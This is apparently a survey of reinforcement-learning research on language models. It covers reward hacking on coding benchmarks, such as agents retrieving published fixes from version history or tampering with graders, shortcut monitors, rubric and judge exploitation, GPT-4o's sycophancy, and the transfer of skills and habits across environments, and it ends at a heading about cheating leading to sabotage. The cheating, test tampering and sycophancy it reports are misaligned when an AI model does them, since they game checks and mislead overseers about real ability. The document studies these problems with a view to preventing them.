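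Agents need the network to install packages and read documentation, so instead of cutting it off, the team added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to a repository and a tool for network access, and returns a message that the action is prohibited. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose during training both with and without this block. With the block, the model also learned to work for longer, and its average number of turns rose from 50 to 130. Without it, the model became better at retrieving the published fixes as its general ability grew.

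A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a policy is learning to program. Some of the unblocked gain was probably real, since an agent that finds more fixes may also be getting better at ordinary work. We can't tell how much from the gap between the curves, because the two runs produced different policies. A fairer measure would be the score of the policy trained without the block when it is tested with the block on.

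Other developers have found similar leaks. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that searched a repository's history for future changes during training. At the AI company Poolside, a training run's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Adams, Patankar and Martin write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that they became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no similar jump. The agent had been finding the reference solutions in the version history. After they fixed this, they found more cheating.

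Reinforcement learning does not always produce cheating so easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to learn to cheat on these problems. They suspect that Qwen 3 models that learn to cheat on one problem don't readily do so on others. In the Qwen team's own runs, finding the published fix worked on task after task, which may have made that approach easier to learn.

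### Penalising shortcuts during training

The Qwen team's manual checks suggested that the block had effectively eliminated the cheating. But their later paper, *The Verification Horizon*, found that removing known leaks was not enough for another model, Qwen-Turbo. Overall, 60.0% of its training rollouts passed the tests. The pass rate was 72.3% among the 4.3% of rollouts that retrieved a solution, but only 41.5% among the 8.3% that tampered with the grading software, perhaps because the model tampered most when it was stuck. Retrieval was therefore the habit GRPO was most likely to reinforce.

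The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each rollout, including its commands, network use and edits, and penalises suspicious steps. After each stage of training, another agent looked for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. They tested the trained models on three benchmarks. The figures below are averages, with the total added.

| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
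|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. Late in training, its pass rate stayed high while its rate of clean passes fell sharply. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models.

The 20-point improvement in clean passes overstates the gain in ability, though. The team counted every pass with a detected shortcut as a failure, and the unmonitored model could probably have solved some of those tasks without a shortcut. The monitor that scored both models had also helped train one of them, so any shortcut that model had learned to hide from it would count as a clean pass. An independent human check would help settle how much of the 0.6% is real.

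### Is checking the work now the bottleneck?

*The Verification Horizon* covers four types of grader. The Qwen team matched each to a type of work rather than comparing them on the same tasks.

| Grader | Type of work | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a monitor | Fixing bugs | Clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| A judge model that checks a rubric while a program operates the page | Building web pages | Score on a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
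| Users' reactions in real conversations | Everyday programming | SWE-bench Verified rose from 54.2% to 59.8% |
| An agent that inspects and tests the whole program | Writing large projects from scratch | Picked the best attempt 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9% with earlier instructions |

The results also come from different training methods. The web-page result comes from training on the best of four attempts, and the user-reaction result comes from preference training on recorded conversations. For the agent in the last row, the team used each project's original tests to choose the best of up to four attempts. Giving the agent still more detailed instructions lowered its accuracy to 59.6%.

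The team conclude from this work that checking code has become harder than writing it. People seldom state everything they want, and often notice an omission only when they see a program that gets it wrong. Training then favours programs that exploit whatever the grader does not check, and a stronger policy can find more of these gaps. The team want a grader that is cheap, checks for what people want, and remains reliable when a policy is trained against it. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they check little of what people want. Judge models check more but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too expensive to grade millions of rollouts. The team therefore argue that no fixed grader can work indefinitely, and that developers must keep improving the grader along with the policy.

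They had to update the monitor's list throughout training, which supports this. But they also call reward hacking an inevitable result of continued training on an imperfect reward, which is a stronger claim than the theorem they cite by Skalse and colleagues.

Mathematical proof avoids part of the problem. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the grader is a program that checks whether code provably meets a formal specification. A training step for a model with 35 billion parameters takes about an hour. Updating the model takes just over half of that time, and generating rollouts takes about a third. Checking is part of the remainder, so it isn't the bottleneck, though writing the specification may be. A proof that the shop's function meets its specification doesn't show that the function is correct if the specification doesn't state whether the $50 threshold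 applies before or after the discount.

The Qwen team also cite Rice's theorem, under which no program can correctly decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. A proof checker can still work despite this limit because it doesn't need to decide every case. It can reject any program that comes without a valid proof, including some that are correct.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

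Models can also take shortcuts other than finding published answers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up code. Each job could be done honestly but also offered ways to cheat, such as reading the grader's notes, altering the grading code or inventing the results of a skipped step. A program that the agent could not access recalculated the answers, and fixed rules were used to search the agent's log for shortcuts, so a rollout could be classed as both correct and dishonest.

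The table gives the share of attempts with a detected shortcut for eight of the models. The hard versions offered the same shortcuts but required more work to solve without them.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
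| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining. V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated at least 12% of the time in each of the four types of task, and V3 cheated less than 1% of the time. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Thaman does not attribute it to reinforcement learning alone, because the rest of the models' later training also differed. For instance, R1-Zero was not trained on examples of good behaviour after its reinforcement learning. The two Claude 4.5 models also went through reinforcement learning, as part of a longer process, and Thaman did not find them cheating on the standard tasks.

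When Thaman linked steps into longer jobs, cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first to be graded on data the agent couldn't see. Agents could check their own work on the earlier steps, so they may turn to shortcuts when they can no longer tell whether honest work will succeed. In 72% of the cheating attempts where the model's reasoning was visible, the model explicitly justified the shortcut, usually as an efficient way to do the job.

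### Do stronger models cheat more?

Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, but Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found in *ImpossibleBench* that stronger models generally cheated more. They changed the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the instructions, then told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 did so on 76% of one set of tasks based on SWE-bench, but on only 2.9% of a similar set of short programming puzzles. Among the Claude models, however, the newer ones cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

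*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes an audit by the software company Cursor. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, and judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points. GPT models generally lost less than the newest Claude models.

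Opus 4.8 used retrieved fixes in 63% of its successes, which made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but the score fell by only 14 points when restrictions on internet access blocked those fixes. If its other successes were unaffected, the model could solve, without looking up the answer, roughly three quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved a fix. The drop may overstate its dependence on the fixes, since the restrictions also removed useful documentation. But the model might remember some fixes from its earlier training, which restricting internet access would not prevent.

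These studies disagree partly because they measure different things.

| Study | What it counts | Can honest work succeed? | Result for stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible score minus hidden score | Yes, but it is often very hard | Smaller gap |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passes on tests that contradict the instructions | No | Generally more cheating, except among Claude models |
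| Jain | Retrieved fixes, and points lost without access to them | Usually | More among newer Claude models, less clear among GPT models |

How often a model cheats successfully depends on how often it needs to cheat, how willing it is, and how good it is at cheating. Greater ability makes honest work more likely to succeed, which should reduce the gap in the first study. Deliberate exploits were rare in that study, and a weak model that builds a poor database has a large gap even if it was trying to do the job properly. In the second study, honest work always fails, so greater ability can only help a model cheat. In Cursor's audit, honest work often succeeds, but looking up the answer can be easier, and a stronger model is better at finding it.

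A model's willingness to cheat depends on its training, which differs between companies and can change from one model to the next. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview had a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to cheat, the rate fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. But Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same set of software tasks. Rogero also calls the overall evidence on stronger models mixed.

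Recognising a test may also affect how a model behaves. Snorkel AI (2026) found signs that Claude Fable 5 recognised it was taking a benchmark in 49.0% of attempts, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for GPT-5.5. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 tasks. These signs often appeared alongside searches for leaked solutions. A model that recognises a public benchmark can reasonably infer that an answer exists somewhere.

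### Making the environment harder to exploit

Simple precautions prevent many of these shortcuts. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code, checked each step and required a stricter output format. Detected cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grading code was the most effective single measure, but all four together worked much better. Detection rules based on known shortcuts can miss new ones, so the true rates of cheating may be higher.

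*Maco-RL* (2026) found that models copied reference code left in the environment, so it removed the extra copies and any history that revealed the fix. It also restored the protected test files before scoring so that agents couldn't raise their scores by editing them. Zhong and colleagues found that making tests read-only prevented such edits but not other kinds of cheating, while hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made models worse at ordinary tasks. Letting agents report a faulty task and stop cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

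These measures can make the environment less like a real workplace. Programmers look up documentation, search a project's history and read its tests, and an agent trained without any of these gets no practice in using them. It also gets no practice in leaving a published fix alone, because a sealed environment neither rewards nor penalises copying one. The Qwen team's monitor lets the agent keep more of its normal access and penalises misuse, but it relies on another grader that the policy might learn to fool.

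## What does a model learn when a rubric or a judge model decides the reward?

No test suite can check medical advice or an explanation of a research field. For tasks like these, developers often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one question, and have a second language model, the judge, decide which criteria an answer meets. The judge's verdicts determine the reward.

A model trained against a rubric learns to meet more of the criteria, and some of that is real improvement. But it also learns to write much longer answers. When judges read those answers without the rubric, they often rate them below the answers the same model wrote before training.

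### From criteria to a score

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints all 16 criteria of a rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. The rubric is for a question about the usual age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some criteria cover the facts, such as that the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 and peaks between 2 and 3. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Two reward a brief answer that stays on the subject of age.

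Each criterion has a weight, and the judge marks it as met or not met. The reward is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Some rubrics also list faults, each with a weight that is added to an answer's score if the answer avoids the fault. GRPO uses these scores the same way it uses test results.

A parent would probably be happy with the answer "Usually between 1 and 4, with a peak between 2 and 3." That answer meets 4 of the 16 criteria, so it scores 0.25 if all the weights are equal. A page-long answer that meets every criterion except the two on brevity and focus would score 0.875.

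A careless judge might accept "loose ligaments" in place of the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and a stronger judge would correct that mistake. But only a better rubric can keep the page from outscoring the sentence, because even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly would score the page higher.

### When the judge misapplies the criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and RubricHub rubrics, in separate runs on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. In each subject, one copy of the model got its rewards from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, and another from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, then graded the trained models' answers.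 Because the panel used the same rubrics as the training judges, any difference between their scores comes from the graders.

On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, it stayed between 15 and 21% in medicine and between 19 and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

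The judge gave undeserved credit in three ways, roughly equally often. It credited answers that met only part of a criterion, claims that the answer only implied, and statements that were on the right topic but did not make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same.

Judges make similar mistakes with agents, such as passing a run in which the agent politely confirms a booking that failed. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) rewrote a judge's rubric using runs whose true outcome they knew. The judge then passed 11.5% of failed τ-bench runs, down from 17.3%, a difference of only three runs.

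Mahmoud and colleagues' panel can also be wrong. They compared the graders with medical experts on a separate set of answers, using a 0-to-100 measure of agreement. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so many of the credits that the panel rejected may have been ordinary disagreements. There is better evidence against GPT-4o-mini, because the model trained with it also declined after step 200 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by that step and then fell to 27.7%, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 31.6%.

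Few developers can afford to run three leading models throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal for when to stop, based on the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write answers, and calculate

gap = average log-probability of the answers' tokens without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy becomes more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising until about the end of training. But the gap only measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

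### When the rubric leaves something out

To test the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model's answers. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
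|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training with the weaker judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training with the stronger judge lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31.

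The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly list things to include. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while those for avoiding errors or other faults carried only 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should contain, but they can't list every way it might mislead or ramble.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine name something to include, and the tenth requires that the answer contain no errors. Suppose also that adding a sentence has a 20% chance of meeting a new criterion and a 10% chance of introducing a false claim. On average, the sentence raises the score by 0.02 through the new criterion and lowers it by at most 0.01 through the error. Errors after the first don't lower the score further, and length never lowers it. The policy can therefore raise its expected score by adding sentences as long as they have a fair chance of meeting another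 criterion.

The trained model behaved as this arithmetic predicts. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It met 42.5% of the criteria for things to include, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the other criteria, down from 51.6%.

The policy also never sees the rubric during training, so it has to learn what rubrics usually contain. Its largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which suit almost any medical question. The share of those criteria it met rose from 25.6% before training to 60.4% after. For specific facts, which vary by question, the share rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. The untrained model could already supply most of the required content when told what it was. The panel scored it at 75% with the rubric in its prompt and 25% without. Training with GPT-4o-mini never raised the no-rubric score above 38%.

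The fall in factual correctness may not mean that the model became less accurate about any given fact. The rating scale counted errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so a longer answer can get a lower rating even if each claim is just as reliable. As the model met more of the criteria for what to include, the share of its claims that were false hardly changed, but the number rose, so a patient would still read more false statements.

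The judges also had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which favoured the original model. No doctors or patients compared the answers. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, the judges' rating of overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

### Hiding some of the criteria

Yang and colleagues tracked the decline while training Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to 1,000 of HealthBench's harder questions. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points between its peak and step 600. By then, every science answer ran to the length limit, and most consisted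 of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with reward models.

A remedy called Rubric Dropout hides a random share of the criteria at each training step, leaving at least three. Every answer to a question in that step is scored on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge already grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

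Suppose an answer leads the average of its group by *d*ₖ weighted points on criterion *k*. If training hides each criterion with probability *f*, then

average lead = (1 − *f*) × sum of the *d*ₖ

variance of the lead = *f*(1 − *f*) × sum of the *d*ₖ²

Hiding criteria shrinks every answer's average lead by the same factor, which makes no difference once GRPO has rescaled the rewards. But the variance depends on how many criteria contribute to the lead. One answer might lead by 4 points on a single criterion, and another by 1 point on each of four. With half the criteria hidden, both lead by 2 on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Training therefore gives a steadier signal for general improvement than for a trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion.

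Yang and colleagues offer this mechanism as an intuition and do not claim to have established it. One weakness is that a trick may satisfy several similar criteria at once and so look like general improvement. If four criteria repeat the same demand, and each is hidden independently half of the time, all four are hidden together only about 6% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding each group together, which removes the demand half of the time.

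Independently hiding half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores rose less, from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine and from 67.5% to 69.8% in science, so the main benefit was a slower decline. In medicine, a developer who used an independent judge to stop the ordinary run at its peak would have had a better model than late training with hidden criteria produced.

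Only one setting was run more than once, and its two results differed by 3.1 points. With half the criteria hidden, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 26.2% on the medical questions in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% with no criteria hidden. The larger model's 2-point medical gain could therefore be luck, though the 7-point science gain is less likely to be. Hiding similar criteria together added another 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest of those gains is measured against the worse of the two repeated runs.

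### Repairing rubrics and discounting doubtful scores

A rubric can lack necessary criteria even when its existing ones are hidden. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for missing criteria before training starts. One language model tries to write a bad answer that still meets every criterion. For a question about the capital of France, a rubric that checks only for "Paris" would pass an answer that places Paris in Asia. A quality judge that has not seen the rubric confirms the flaw, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

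The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score in 77.1% of comparisons, versus 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. They were hardly any longer. The gain over the single attempt was 7 points when the model actually wrote the bad answer, but only 1.6 points when it just described possible flaws.

Policies trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons between methods. But GPT-4.1-mini judged the training and GPT-4.1 judged the final tests, and the two models may have similar biases. Training also lasted only about 47 updates, while the independent score in the dropout experiment peaked around step 240. The results show that better rubrics help early in training, but the runs were too short to test whether they prevent the later decline.

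Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, leave the rubric unchanged but give answers less weight in training when their rubric scores look too high. A second judge scores every answer without the rubric. If the rubric score is no more than about 0.16 above the second judge's score, the answer keeps its full weight. The weight falls to 0.49 when the difference is 0.2, and to 0.07 when it is 0.3.

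STAR-GRPO applies the weights before calculating the group's average, because one inflated score also lowers the other answers' advantages. Suppose seven answers score 0 and a doubtful one scores 1. Ordinary GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of −0.38, and shrinking the doubtful answer's advantage afterwards would not change that. If STAR-GRPO gives the doubtful answer a weight of 0.07, the other seven advantages are at most 0.01 in magnitude.

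Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions, once with STAR-GRPO and once with ordinary GRPO. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training, grade both models. The STAR-GRPO model scored 31.7% and the GRPO model scored 27.1%, although the training judge scored the STAR-GRPO model slightly lower than the GRPO model. The share of criteria that only the training judge credited was 24.6% with GRPO and 22.0% with STAR-GRPO. These figures come from a single checkpoint of each run.

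RubricArmor repairs the criteria once per question, before training, so it can fix only flaws that were anticipated. STAR-GRPO can respond to tricks that appear during training, but it needs a second judge call for every rollout. It has no effect if both judges overrate an answer by the same amount, and Tian and colleagues prove that no method based only on the difference between two scores could detect such a case. A developer could use both methods, since RubricArmor improves the criteria and STAR-GRPO limits the damage from those that remain faulty.

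### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's increased sycophancy partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report testing it by retraining the model without the thumbs ratings.

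A small change in how rewards are weighted can reverse what training favours. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 1 point more than a flattering one, while users' ratings give the flattering reply 3 points more. If users' ratings have 10% of the weight, the frank reply scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points higher overall. If they have 30%, it scores 0.2 points lower.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a reply felt at the time, so it can't reflect whether the advice later turned out well. A simulated user's rating has the same limitation.

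The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was a poor independent check because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and so partly measured what training had just optimised. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

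### Why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains its models' habit of using the words "goblin" and "gremlin". ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained its models for with a reward for playful language. The company does not describe how it calculated that reward. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, outputs containing either word tended to receive a higher reward than outputs for the same task without them.

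The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in all other responses. The habit also spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it.

OpenAI concluded that the style had spread from one setting to the other. Reusing the models' own outputs as training examples could then reinforce it. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples, and identified similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

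No evaluation score fell because of the goblins, and a single mention of one does no harm. Overuse shows up only across many answers, so a grader that reads them one at a time can't detect it. OpenAI first measured the habit after GPT-5.1 came out, when users complained that the model was too familiar and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in their check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but this did not seem alarming, and the company found the connection to the Nerdy personality only after noticing a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

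OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. Comparing how often successive models use each word could reveal such a habit earlier, without anyone guessing which word to look for.

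## Which skills and habits carry over beyond the training environment?

OpenAI rewarded playful language only under the Nerdy prompt, but its models also began to mention goblins when that prompt was absent. Useful skills can carry over too, though models usually improve much less in unfamiliar environments than in the training environment. Cheating also carries over. In one experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests later sabotaged safety research.

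### Corecraft, a simulated computer shop

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do customer support for a fictional online seller of PC parts. Their environment, Corecraft, has 23 tools for searching or changing more than 2,500 records, such as customers, orders and warranty terms. It copies some nuisances of real business software. For example, its search tool returns at most 10 results, with no warning when it leaves some out. When asked for all the November orders for a product, GPT-5.2 got exactly 10, going back only to 18 November, and treated them as the complete list.

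Mehta and colleagues used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, an open Chinese model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, and the reward was the share of criteria that the final answer met, as graded by a judge model. After one pass through the training tasks, the share of 150 held-out tasks on which the model met every criterion rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

The held-out tasks involve the same company and tools, so some of that gain could come from familiarity with Corecraft. The model also improved on benchmarks from other developers.

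| Benchmark | What the model must do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | Make one function call | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel | Make several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Serve a shop's customers | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Complete long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The τ²-Bench result is the least surprising, because that benchmark also simulates customer service for a shop. Toolathlon is less like the training tasks, with jobs such as managing servers and grading coursework. The trained model solved about seven more of Toolathlon's 108 tasks per run, and the number it solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. This is good evidence that it learned something in Corecraft that is useful elsewhere.

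The evidence that realism caused the transfer is much weaker. Mehta and colleagues point to a world built around varied and difficult tasks, rubrics written by experts, and realistic workflows. They say only that these features are "consistent with the observed transfer", although a workshop abstract, Mehta (2026), in *Corecraft*, attributes the transfer to them outright. No control varied realism alone, and Mehta and colleagues leave comparisons with degraded versions of Corecraft, such as one with synthetic tasks or fewer records, to future work. They also did not train GLM 4.6 in any other environment, so a less realistic one might have produced the same gains.

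The longer paper's six authors all work at Surge AI, which built Corecraft as the first of a suite of training environments. The paper doesn't say whether Surge sells them, but a company that makes realistic environments has an interest in showing that realism works.

### Transfer between simple environments

Skills can also transfer between environments that are not very realistic. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The five were WebShop, a search task, a crafting game, the household game ALFWorld and the grid world BabyAI. On average, the models improved by 51 and 41 points in the environment they trained in, but by only 3.3 and 3.4 points in the others.

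Some pairs did much better than that average. Training on the search task raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box. Afterwards it searched for the key details, which helps in both tasks.

Training on BabyAI instead lowered the same model's WebShop score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on the list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model also trained with the list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36.

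Xi and colleagues also trained models in two environments, one after the other. Training the larger model on WebShop alone raised its score in the crafting game by 7 points, and adding a second environment increased the gain to between 10 and 16 points. This suggests that variety helps, although the extra training may also explain some of the improvement. The order also made a large difference in the crafting game, where a model trained on BabyAI and then on search scored almost 16 points higher than one trained in the reverse order.

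### Realism and irrelevant detail

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of an environment that help a model trained there do well elsewhere. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. Before this training, the model had learned from recorded rollouts in every environment except Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle on a grid. The table shows the model's average success rate across the three test environments. For the last column, they added irrelevant text to what the model read during training.

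| Training environment | Before training | After training | After training with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, a household | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |
| SciWorld, a laboratory | 24.8% | 22.5% | not reported |

Training made the model worse elsewhere in every case, by an amount that varied with the training environment. Xi and colleagues instead found small gains on average, perhaps because their models had no earlier training in the test environments and so had less skill there to lose.

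Realism did not explain the differences in how well skills transferred. ALFWorld's tasks resemble SciWorld's, but the policy trained on ALFWorld succeeded in SciWorld only 10.0% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the one trained on Sokoban and 18.0% before training. Liu and colleagues instead point to how much text the policy has to read at each step and how long a plan the task requires. Four environments are too few to establish this, and the researchers call their evidence indicative.

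They then tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text to half of the training rollouts. A household scene might include a monitor showing a random shopping page, while the goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. Success rates in unseen environments rose in all six comparisons, by a relative 6 to 33%. (These figures are calculated from the paper's success rates. For one of the two starting models, the paper prints higher percentages than those rates imply.) After training on WebShop, the added text recovered nearly all of the loss.

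Adding a random shopping page to a simulated household doesn't make it more like a real one. Under the simulation lemma, a simulator can leave out details that don't affect the task, but the lemma covers only one environment and its simulation. A policy trained without such distractions may do badly in a different environment full of them. The misleading search snippets in Qwen-AgentWorld also seemed to help.

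Liu and colleagues' earlier training on recorded rollouts had mixed effects. Training on Sokoban then lowered WebShop success by only 11% in the model that had been trained on WebShop recordings, compared with 56% in a model that had not. But the recordings did not cover the Sokoban puzzle, and training on WebShop lowered Sokoban success by 36% in the model trained on the recordings, while slightly raising it in the other.

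These experiments isolate the effect of irrelevant text and give some evidence on variety, but they do not isolate the effect of fidelity. To test fidelity directly, researchers could train one copy of a model in Corecraft as it is and another in a version whose search tool always returns every result, then compare the two on outside benchmarks.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

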